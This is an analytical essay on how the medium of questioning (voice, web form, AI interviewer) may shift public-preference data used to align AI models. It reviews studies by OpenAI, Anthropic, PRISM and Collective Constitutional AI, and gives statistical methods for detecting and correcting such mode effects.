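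Agreement was high on honesty, which is easier to praise in front of anyone, and on admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps mentioned earlier were on political, sexual and conspiracy-related content, where a survey researcher would expect a mode effect. In Pew's experiment, people were harsher about opposing politicians on the web than by phone, and in Smith's data, more people condemned premarital sex when a school-age child was present. The evidence is thinner for conspiracy theories, but someone who thinks vaccines are a plot can usually guess how a stranger will react, and may prefer to avoid the argument.

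It would be tempting to conclude that people working privately at a screen revealed views they would have hidden from an interviewer. But everyone in the study worked at a screen, so there is nothing to compare their rankings with except the model's. The gap on any topic combines at least three things:

observed gap = disagreement people would have in any medium + shift due to the medium + ranker's misreading of the Spec.

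OpenAI observed only the total. Suppose people agreed with the ranker on 65% of comparisons about erotica (an invented figure). They might have agreed on 80% if they had given their rankings aloud to an interviewer, or still on 65% because the Spec is stricter than they would like, and the data would look identical in both cases.

OpenAI also acknowledges that when people ranked the replies, they judged each difference in behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Its example is erotica, which people considered without thinking about children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. Similarly, someone who ranks four replies to a single political question has no particular reason to think about the same reply persuading millions of voters. OpenAI says that more consequential changes to the Spec need more deliberation and expert input. That seems right,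 because the Spec contains rules for everyone, whereas the study collected something closer to private reactions to single cases.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. An automated process looked for edits to the Spec that would bring the model's rankings closer to people's. A researcher also proposed edits after reading the responses, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported those edits. The two methods could lead to different edits if people rank a crude joke first but give a more respectable reason for their choice. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated process had missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they endorsed the final proposals.

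### What CoVal added

CoVal makes people's reasons easier to inspect. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants in OpenAI's study rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, with a negative rating meaning the chatbot should avoid the behaviour. They could also write and rate their own criteria. After removing unusable material, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

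One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for the economics alone, with no moral commentary, while others called for an assessment of how polygyny affects women. A ranking of replies could not have shown this disagreement as clearly. CoVal also has a condensed version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. For this prompt, it kept criteria calling for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

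In a test of the criteria, 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 new) ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons. In the group's combined ranking, the higher-scoring reply came first in about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's overall preference better than an individual's.

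Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers. Their scoring formula gives such criteria extra influence:

weight of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

Only the author of a new criterion rated it, while about 17 participants could rate the ready-made ones for a typical prompt. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as an equally popular one rated only by its author. This sensibly guards against eccentric suggestions, but it also gives whoever drafts the first six criteria considerable influence over the result.

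CoVal cannot show whether people would rate the criteria differently if they heard them or answered aloud. But if, for example, listeners and readers ranked replies about sex differently, their ratings of the criteria could help a developer see whether the two groups disagreed about sexual content or the listeners just disliked a long warning.

### Anthropic's survey and interviews

Anthropic's two exercises look more like a comparison of media, because both asked people about their worries within a few weeks of each other. The web survey ran from November 1 to December 11, 2025, and during one week in December Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its AI interviewer.

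| | Public Record survey | AI interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | 22.3% |
| Cognitive dependency | 56% | 16.3% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 13.6% |
| Who answered | Americans aged 16 and over from an online panel, weighted to match the population | Claude users around the world who accepted an invitation |
| Question | flag harms on a list of 20 and rate each one | open question about worries, after one about hopes |
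| What counted | at least "somewhat worried" | Claude classified the answer under that topic |
| Who asked | a form | Claude, with follow-up questions |

The survey percentages are roughly three to four times as high. So much else differed that we can't conclude from this gap that people hide their fears from an AI made by the company they are worried about, or that a friendly conversation calms them down.

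Some of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI. In the interviews, North Americans raised jobs and the economy slightly more often than average, at 24.6%. Comparing daily users in the survey with North Americans in the interviews reduces the gap on jobs from about 42 points to 29. The groups still differ, since the interviewees had chosen Claude and then volunteered to talk about AI.

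The question probably matters more. Anthropic reports that at least a quarter of survey respondents were worried about every one of the 20 harms, and that more than half were worried about the three in the table. The average respondent was therefore worried about at least

0.64 + 0.56 + 0.52 + (17 × 0.25) ≈ 6

of them. Interviewees raised an average of 2.3 concerns. A checklist reminds people of dangers they would not have thought to mention, and it takes little effort to flag one more. The survey also set a low bar, since "somewhat worried" was the second-lowest point on a five-point scale.

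The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the vision the person had just described, or to what they valued. Someone who hoped AI would help her learn Spanish might answer with a fear about lazy students and never mention her job, even if she was as worried about losing it as someone who ticked the box for job loss.

The numbers also depend on how Claude classified the answers. "Jobs and economy" covered inequality and stagnant wages as well as unemployment, so it was broader than the survey's item. In a separate analysis of benefits and harms mentioned anywhere in the interviews, 18% of people raised economic displacement. The share raising unreliability changed more, from 26.7% when the classifier looked for answers to the question about worries to 37% when it covered the whole interview. A different way of counting can therefore change a share by about ten points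 even when the medium stays the same.

Follow-up questions from Claude, the interviewer, clearly affected what people said about their hopes. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible for them, they talked about getting home to their families. Anthropic treats this second answer as the underlying desire. It could be, but under Zaller and Feldman's model the question may just have brought family to mind.

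Nobody knows how much of the 42-point gap on job loss is due to the medium. The medium could even have narrowed the gap, if Claude's questions drew out worries that people would not have bothered to type into an empty box. Anthropic warns that asking about hopes first and interviewing people who already found Claude useful may have made the answers more positive.

### PRISM's open answers

PRISM shows more clearly how much the format of a question can matter, because the same people answered both kinds of question in one online survey. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the 1,500 short texts in which participants wrote their own rules for an AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But Kirk and colleagues report that when participants used sliders to rate what mattered to them, factuality, fluency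 and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Evidently, many people who considered factual replies important did not think to ask for them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the written answers, which averaged 40 words, as "top of mind". People may have left out whatever they took for granted. The open question was better at revealing what people meant. Some who wanted truth asked for facts from reputable sources, others for all sides of an argument, and a few for views that experts might reject. They would all have given the same high score on a slider labelled "factual".

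People also attached conditions to their rules, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it. The question invited them to say how the AI should adapt to different situations, so they may have added more conditions than they would have unprompted. Even so, people can't express such conditions by choosing between two replies.

Participants openly disagreed on two topics. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, with some calling the idea creepy. About 11% mentioned guardrails. Of these, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. Most participants mentioned neither topic, so these figures describe only the people who cared enough to bring them up. Training one reward model on everyone's choices would tend to favour the larger side on both topics.

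The percentages are less precise than they look. When two people independently sorted a 10% sample of the answers, their agreement was κ = 0.49, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If each coder found a value in half the answers, that level of agreement would mean they agreed on about 75% of the answers, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the question by voice would add another problem, because spoken answers tend to be longer than typed ones, which gives a coder more opportunities to find a value in them. The share of answers coded for truthfulness could rise from 49% to 60% even if respondents cared no more about truth.

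Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked whether people rewarded what they had asked for. In a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of these had at least one error. In two cases the participant chose the reply with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2023, but these cases suggest why written rules and ratings can conflict, especially on the conspiracy-related topics where OpenAI later found gaps.

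### The replies people could choose from

A ranking can only show preferences among the options offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to draw on her faith, and others would want a secular reply. If all the replies are secular, nobody's ranking can reveal a preference for a religious one.

To see how often this happens, they worked with YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four written replies, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 AI models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' replies leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's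 preferences.

The usual way to collect preference data is to sample several replies independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from a single model this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that reflected traditional values. When they told the model to write four replies representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled replies, including PRISM's, barely learned to favour a given set of values, whereas those trained on the more varied replies beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge, not people, chose the preferred replies in the training experiment, so it tests what models can learn from the data rather than what any group of people wants.

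The same limitation applies to comparisons between media. If four replies all take the same view of religion, listeners and readers cannot express different views of religion by judging them, so the experiment will find no mode effect, however large the true one is. Results from the PRISM replies may therefore understate how much a voice changes judgements about values.

Community Alignment would be a better starting point for such a comparison. Each conversation opens with three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary one, and at least ten people judged the replies to 2,582 of the prompts. Researchers could use these repeated judgments to estimate how much readers disagree with one another before attributing any disagreement to hearing the replies instead of reading them. In PRISM, only one person rated each set of replies.

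### Exercises in which people see each other's answers

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI read other people's ideas but did not discuss them. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and submit their own for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues required everyone to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before writing one. PRISM's participants, by contrast, wrote their rules without seeing anyone else's. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI also described themselves in the instructions as AI researchers who wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values, which may have encouraged people to suggest rules an AI company would like.

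The researchers chose rules that had support across groups with different opinions. They sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses it. With 81% in the second group, it would score 0.729 and get in. A medium that made everyone a little more agreeable might change nothing, because the cut-off would rise too, but a small shift in one group's view of one statement could decide whether it became a rule.

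Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on these rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. This is evidence that the rules were usable, but it does not show that people would have chosen the same rules in an interview.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes an earlier exercise, from June 2023, in which 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public. Their top priority was to avoid relying too much on systems that nobody fully understands. Six participants then joined a roundtable with OpenAI, where they again raised overreliance. That participants raised this worry both on a website and in a meeting with the company is mildly encouraging. But six people are far too few to show whether participants generally soften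 their criticism when they meet a developer, and the opening words of the sentence had already prompted everyone to think about safety.

Global Dialogues uses discussion on a much larger scale, with six rounds in 2025. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, and AI helps facilitate and translate them. The organisers say that people answer after considering trade-offs and disagreement, unlike in an ordinary poll. But the sessions are much shorter than the weekend that participants in the Meta and Stanford forums spent on chatbots, so the answers probably fall somewhere between first reactions and considered judgement.

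Fifty-eight percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This might be their considered view, but they had just taken part in a discussion that an AI helped to run, which might have influenced their answers. The figure might also partly reflect the kind of person who signs up for online studies, since Prolific, an online recruitment company, supplies the participants. In some countries, people might be more cautious about criticising politicians where others can read what they write, which would lower the figure. To find out whether the discussion made a difference, the organisers would need similar people to answer the same question alone.

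Such details matter because AI companies and governments use the results. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among its users. For 2026, it planned to add panels that survey the same people repeatedly. This would make it easier to ask some of them the same question in a different medium and see whose answers change.

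## Testing for a mode effect and correcting for it

Panels make it easier to ask people the same question twice, but a team can also test whether the medium changes people's answers in a single exercise, provided it assigns people to media at random. The test has four steps, the last of which is to check whether the effect would change a rule or a model.

### Step one: assign people to media at random

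The team should recruit people before assigning them to a medium, tell them that they may have to speak or type, and check that they can do both. If it assigns them before inviting them, each medium will attract different people. In *Mode Effects Between Mobile Web and Telephone Surveys on Patient Experience Scores*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,200 former hospital patients in South Korea to a telephone interview or a web form, then tried to reach them. Of those assigned to each, 22.4% completed the interview and 32.5% completed the form. Although the two assigned groups were alike, the people who responded differed in age. Among patients under 40, 16.4% completed the interview and 37.3% the form, while patients aged 70 and over were slightly more likely to respond by phone.

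The team should also change one part of the medium at a time. Four groups can separate the effect of hearing the question from the effect of speaking the answer:

| | Type the answer | Speak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question | group A | group B |
| Hear the question | group C | group D |

Comparing A and B with C and D gives the effect of hearing the question, and comparing A and C with B and D gives the effect of speaking the answer. Both comparisons use every participant, so testing two features takes no more people than testing one. Everything else should stay the same, including the wording, the number of answer options and the AI model that asks the questions.

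For each group, the team should record how many people start, where they leave and which questions they skip. It should also link interviews to survey answers without needing any action from the participant, for example by putting an ID number in the web link. Wuttke and colleagues recommend this approach after losing interviews that they could not match to the survey.

### Step two: separate measurement from selection

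Because many people leave when they have to speak, the difference between voice and text among those who finish has two parts:

observed difference = (voice answers − text answers, among those who complete voice) + (text answers of voice completers − text answers of text completers)

The first bracket is the measurement effect and the second is the selection effect. The equation always holds, but using it requires knowing what the voice completers would have said by text, and the experiment has not yet produced that number.

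One way to get that number is to ask them. Suppose (all these figures are invented) that 58% of voice completers and 50% of text completers want a blunt chatbot. When the team asks the voice completers again by text, 53% say yes. The eight-point difference then splits into

(58% − 53%) + (53% − 50%) = 5 points of measurement + 3 points of selection.

Asking again can itself change answers, because people may remember what they said or have reconsidered it. People can also answer inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team can allow for such changes by re-asking a random half of the voice completers by voice. If 56% of them say yes the second time, down from 58%, asking again has lowered support by two points. Assuming it has the same effect by text, 55% of voice completers would have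 said yes by text the first time, so the corrected split is three points from measurement and five from selection.

Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2010), in *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, propose comparing a survey that mixes media with a similar survey that uses only one, which avoids asking anyone twice. Suppose the team lets one random group choose its medium. In that group, 60% choose text, and 48% of them say yes. The other 40% choose voice, and 58% of them say yes. In a second random group, everyone has to type, and 50% say yes. If people who prefer text answer alike in both groups, the text answer x of people who prefer voice must satisfy

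0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × x = 50%, so x = 53%.

The measurement effect is again five points. This method requires nearly everyone to finish, and it becomes imprecise when few people choose voice. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, only 28% chose voice. At that share, a two-point error in the all-text figure would become an error of about seven points in x.

Many researchers instead adjust for characteristics such as age and education. Atkeson, Adams and Alvarez (2014), in *Nonresponse and Mode Effects in Self- and Interviewer-Administered Surveys*, used regression and matching to do this when comparing two polls of registered voters. The adjustment works only if the characteristics account for everything that affects both which medium people use and how they answer. Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2014), in *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models*,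 warn that researchers generally ignore such assumptions. Age and sex are usually only weakly related to the opinions in question, according to *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys*. Answers from an earlier round in which everyone used the same medium are much more useful. Vandenplas, Loosveldt and Vannieuwenhuyze (2016) examine another candidate, the medium people say they prefer, in *Assessing the Use of Mode Preference as a Covariate*. A team can ask about this preference in one question before assigning anyone to a medium.

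People who never finish the survey are the hardest to correct for. In the Korean experiment, patients rated their hospital care at 84.9 out of 100 by phone and 81.5 on the web, a gap of 3.4 points. Weighting the respondents to resemble all 3,200 patients raised the gap to 4.1 points, and filling in the missing scores with predictions raised it to 4.6. Both methods assume that patients who didn't answer would have given the same scores as respondents of the same sex, age group, hospital and type of care.

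Choi and colleagues tested that assumption by supposing that the missing patients would have scored up to five points higher or lower than predicted. Since 77.6% of the phone group didn't complete the interview, lowering their predicted scores by five points would reduce the phone average by 0.776 × 5 ≈ 3.9 points and nearly close the gap. Five points is only about a third of a standard deviation, so the missing patients could well have been that much less satisfied than predicted. But this would explain the gap only if the patients who ignored the web form weren't also less satisfied than predicted, which is why Choi and colleagues reasonably consider it unlikely that missing patients account for the mode effect. A team can do the same calculation for people who quit a voice interview.

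### Step three: recruit enough people

For a yes-or-no question, the number of people who have to finish in each medium is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares the team expects to say yes in the two media. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power). Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 people per medium, whereas telling 62% from 48% takes only about 195. The number grows with the square of the precision, so halving the difference roughly quadruples it.

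The table shows the smallest difference between two media that some well-known exercises could have detected with 80% power if they had assigned half of their participants to each medium and asked everyone the same question, on which opinion was evenly split.

| Exercise | People per medium | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collective alignment study; Collective Constitutional AI | about 500 | 9 points |
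| PRISM | 750 | 7 points |
| Community Alignment | about 1,800 | 5 points |
| Anthropic's Public Record | about 26,000 | 1 point |

With 500 people per medium, a team would miss a true five-point effect about two times in three. When it did detect the effect, it would overestimate it, because only an observed difference of more than six points would be statistically significant. A team that finds no significant difference with this sample size should report the range of effects it can't rule out, not that the medium makes no difference.

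These figures are also optimistic for exercises in which people judge different prompts. In OpenAI's study, a typical prompt had about 17 participants. Splitting them between two media would leave eight or nine in each, enough to detect only very large differences. A team that wants to know which topics the medium affects should therefore have everyone judge a small common set of prompts.

A very large survey can test another medium on a small share of its respondents, because the two groups don't have to be the same size. If Anthropic had assigned about 800 of its 52,000 survey respondents to a telephone interview and all had finished, it could have detected a five-point difference. Detecting a difference in the effect between two equally large groups, such as religious and non-religious people, takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

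The formula gives the number of people who must finish. If 35% of those who start by voice leave, as in the Italian trials, about 2,400 people must start for 1,560 to finish. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision but not for the selection effect.

Before choosing p₁ and p₂, the team can look up similar questions in the *Mode Effects Database*, which Tomova, Silverwood and Wright compiled from published experiments. Many of its entries are unadjusted, so they can include selection effects as well as measurement effects. If the team assumes too large an effect, it may recruit too few respondents to detect the real one. Choi and colleagues assumed a difference of half a standard deviation and calculated that they needed 64 respondents per medium. The actual difference was only 0.22 standard deviations, which takes about 330 respondents per medium to detect. They still detected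 it because they had recruited far more patients than they had calculated they needed, to study subgroups.

### Step four: trace the consequence

Whether a mode effect changes a developer's decision depends on how close support is to the decision threshold, as well as on the size of the effect. In Pew's comparison of phone and web surveys, 62% of phone respondents and 48% of web respondents said gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination. If support for a proposed rule differed in the same way, a developer that adopts any rule with majority support would adopt it after a phone survey and reject it after a web survey. If 75% supported the rule by phone, the same 14-point shift would leave support at 61%, and the developer would adopt it either way.

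The team can calculate how many decisions a change of medium would reverse. If support for a batch of proposals is spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a change that lowers every figure by five points reverses one decision in eight, because only proposals with between 50% and 55% support lose their majority. The developer could adopt a rule only if it has a majority in both media. That guards against adopting a rule because of the medium, but it also favours the current rules.

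Pooling answers from different media can teach a reward model a preference that nobody expressed. Suppose 60% of people who read two replies prefer the more detailed one, compared with 45% of people who hear them. The gap in reward that the model learns is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer the more detailed reply. The last column of the table applies the earlier idealised training formula, with β = 5, to a chatbot that starts out giving both replies equally often.

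| Answers used | Prefer the detailed reply | Log-odds | Detailed reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| text only | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| voice only | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |
| equal mix | 52.5% | 0.10 | 62% |

The pooled model learns a slight preference for detail, which describes neither the readers nor the listeners. The size of that preference also depends on how many answers came from each medium. If 80% of the answers came from readers, the share preferring the detailed reply would be 57% and the log-odds 0.28, even though no one's preference had changed.

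Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's inputs "hidden context". They prove that, with enough data and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, standard training ranks replies by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. With more than two replies, this ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 55% of judgements come from readers, who all rank A above B and B above C, and 45% come from listeners, who all rank B above C and C above A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with both B and C, so its average is 55%. B wins only 45% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most judgements favoured A over B. If the data had not included C, the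 model would have scored A higher.

A developer cannot count on finding an unrecorded medium in the data later. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs of replies are not enough to identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. How well a reward model fits is not a reliable warning either. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the choices fit a single scale of reward exactly if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero:

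(A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A) = 0.

This test doesn't detect a consistent bias towards short answers. If listening makes every short reply more appealing by the same amount, the model will fit the listeners' choices perfectly and count the added appeal as part of the reply's quality.

Comparing only overall results can hide such changes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had judged the same pairs of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since each group had only two members per pair. Yet both groups' judgements put the six AI models in the same order. Jha estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change at least one place in a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. The study compared groups of judges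 rather than media, but a team comparing media should also look at judgements of individual replies, because reward models learn from those rather than from the final ranking of models.

### Making the media alike

The easiest remedy is to remove differences that the medium doesn't require. *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* describes Don Dillman's "unified-mode" design, in which researchers write equivalent questionnaires for every medium. A team that has to read replies aloud two at a time could also show them two at a time on screen, and could offer "don't know" in both media or in neither. But a unified design can't make reading the same as listening, and it may rule out something useful, such as comparing four replies on one screen.

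If several questions measure the same attitude, the team can also test whether they work the same way in each medium. The model behind this test is

answer = a + b × attitude + error,

with a and b estimated separately for each medium. If only a differs, people with the same attitude give higher or lower answers in one medium, and the team may be able to subtract the difference. If b differs, the question tracks the attitude more closely in one medium than in the other, so subtracting a constant won't make the answers comparable. In the experiments that *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* reviews, differences were more often in a. Those experiments used well-tested sets of questions, however, and few questions about chatbots have had comparable testing.

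### Adjusting answers to a reference medium

To correct answers for a mode effect, a team needs a reference medium that suits the kind of answer it set out to collect. No statistical method can determine which medium that is. A developer that wants people's private convictions might use a form they complete alone, and one building a voice assistant might use listeners' judgements.

The reference can combine more than one medium. *Evaluating bias of sequential mixed-mode designs against benchmark surveys* describes a Dutch study of crime surveys that used two references. One was a face-to-face survey, and the other combined the answers people give on the web with the mix of people who take part face to face. A developer could similarly use interviewers to recruit people who rarely join online panels, then have them answer on a private form.

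To estimate the correction, the team can re-ask a random subset of its participants in the reference medium, preferably with the safeguards from step two. Suppose 58% of 2,000 voice participants say yes, and the team re-asks 300 of them by text. Of these, 15% switch from yes to no and 10% from no to yes, so support falls by five points. The corrected figure is 53%. But the estimated shift has a standard error of

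√((0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05²) / 300) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points,

which gives a margin of error of nearly six points, compared with about two for the original 58%. As a rough guide, a correction improves an estimate only if the true mode effect is larger than the standard error of the correction. A correction based on 300 people is therefore useful for a five-point effect but could do more harm than good for a one-point effect.

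A correction estimated from one population may not suit another. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* reports a randomised experiment for HCAHPS, the American survey of hospital patients, with 36,001 patients from 46 hospitals. Of these hospitals, 91% had at least 200 beds, compared with 28% of all HCAHPS hospitals. A developer has a similar problem if it estimates a correction from paid annotators and applies it to answers from the general public. It should also estimate the shift separately for groups whose answers might move in opposite directions, as those of Black and white respondents did in Pew's experiment.

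Two common methods don't require asking people again, but they make stronger assumptions about why people used one medium rather than the other. One is to treat the voice answers as missing and predict what those people would have said by text, using the answers of similar people who typed. The other is to control for the medium when studying how two variables are related. Tomova and colleagues warn that both can introduce bias if people's views or circumstances influence which medium they use.

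An extreme example shows how this happens. Suppose 400 people fall into four groups of 100, according to whether they use AI heavily and whether they want fewer refusals, so the two traits are unrelated. Everyone with at least one of these traits chooses voice, and everyone else chooses text. Among those who chose voice, half of the 200 heavy users want fewer refusals, compared with all 100 lighter users. Controlling for the medium therefore creates a relationship between the traits that does not exist among all 400 people. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright found in simulations that controlling for the medium could reverse the sign of a relationship when selection was strong, although they think substantial bias is unlikely in many practical settings.

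Ratings may need only a change of scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fits a separate line for each rater to convert a reward model's scores to that person's rating scale. When there is little data on a rater, the method pulls their line towards the average. It reduced the error in predicting PRISM ratings by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. Fitting a similar line for each medium could correct for the smaller score gaps that listeners reported. But an upward-sloping line cannot change which reply scores higher, so it would not correct for listeners preferring a different reply.

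If the team has no data from a second medium, it can still calculate how large a mode effect would have to be to change its conclusion. A majority of 62% would remain a majority after any shift of less than 12 points, and most published mode effects are smaller than that. A four-point drop would turn 53% into a minority, so the developer should not base a rule on that result without further testing. The calculation needs no new data, so developers could apply it to surveys they have already published.

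### Reporting by medium or letting people choose

Reporting each medium's results separately requires no assumptions about which one is right. The developer of a voice assistant can also give the reward model the medium as an input, so that it scores shorter replies higher in speech and more detailed ones higher in text. This works for style, but a model specification usually needs one rule for both media. It would be strange for a chatbot to refuse a request aloud and fulfil it in writing only because two groups of annotators had used different media. For such rules, the developer can use the separate results to see where it has to make a judgement, and readers can see what it decided.

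If the developer changes its medium between rounds, it should use both media for one round. South Korea's national patient survey moved from telephone to mobile web in 2023, and Choi and colleagues warn that scores could fall because of the switch even if care is no worse. A developer that replaces typed interviews with spoken ones could similarly mistake a mode effect for a change in public opinion.

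Letting people choose their medium increases participation, but it assumes that the developer wants the answer each person gives in their preferred medium. That assumption is reasonable when the aim is to hear people's concerns in their own words. It is less suitable for estimating what percentage of people hold a value, because the estimate will partly depend on how many people choose each medium. A compromise is to let most people choose and randomly assign the rest, which keeps participation high and still lets the team estimate the medium's effect.

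### What every dataset should document

Other researchers can check for a mode effect only if the developer keeps the necessary details. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings, to compare groups of annotators because it contains only combined scores with no record of who gave them. Every dataset of people's views on AI should document:

- how each person received the question and gave the answer, including the screen layout, the synthetic voice and the version of any AI interviewer;
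- who asked, who could overhear or see the answer, and which organisation participants thought would receive it;
- whether people chose their medium or the team assigned it, and how many people started, finished and skipped questions in each;
- the exact wording, the order of the options and any instructions to an AI interviewer;
- each person's separate answers under a pseudonym, with the medium and time of each;
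- some questions that the same people answered twice, in the same medium and in a different one;
- the results before and after any correction, with the reference medium and the reason for choosing it.
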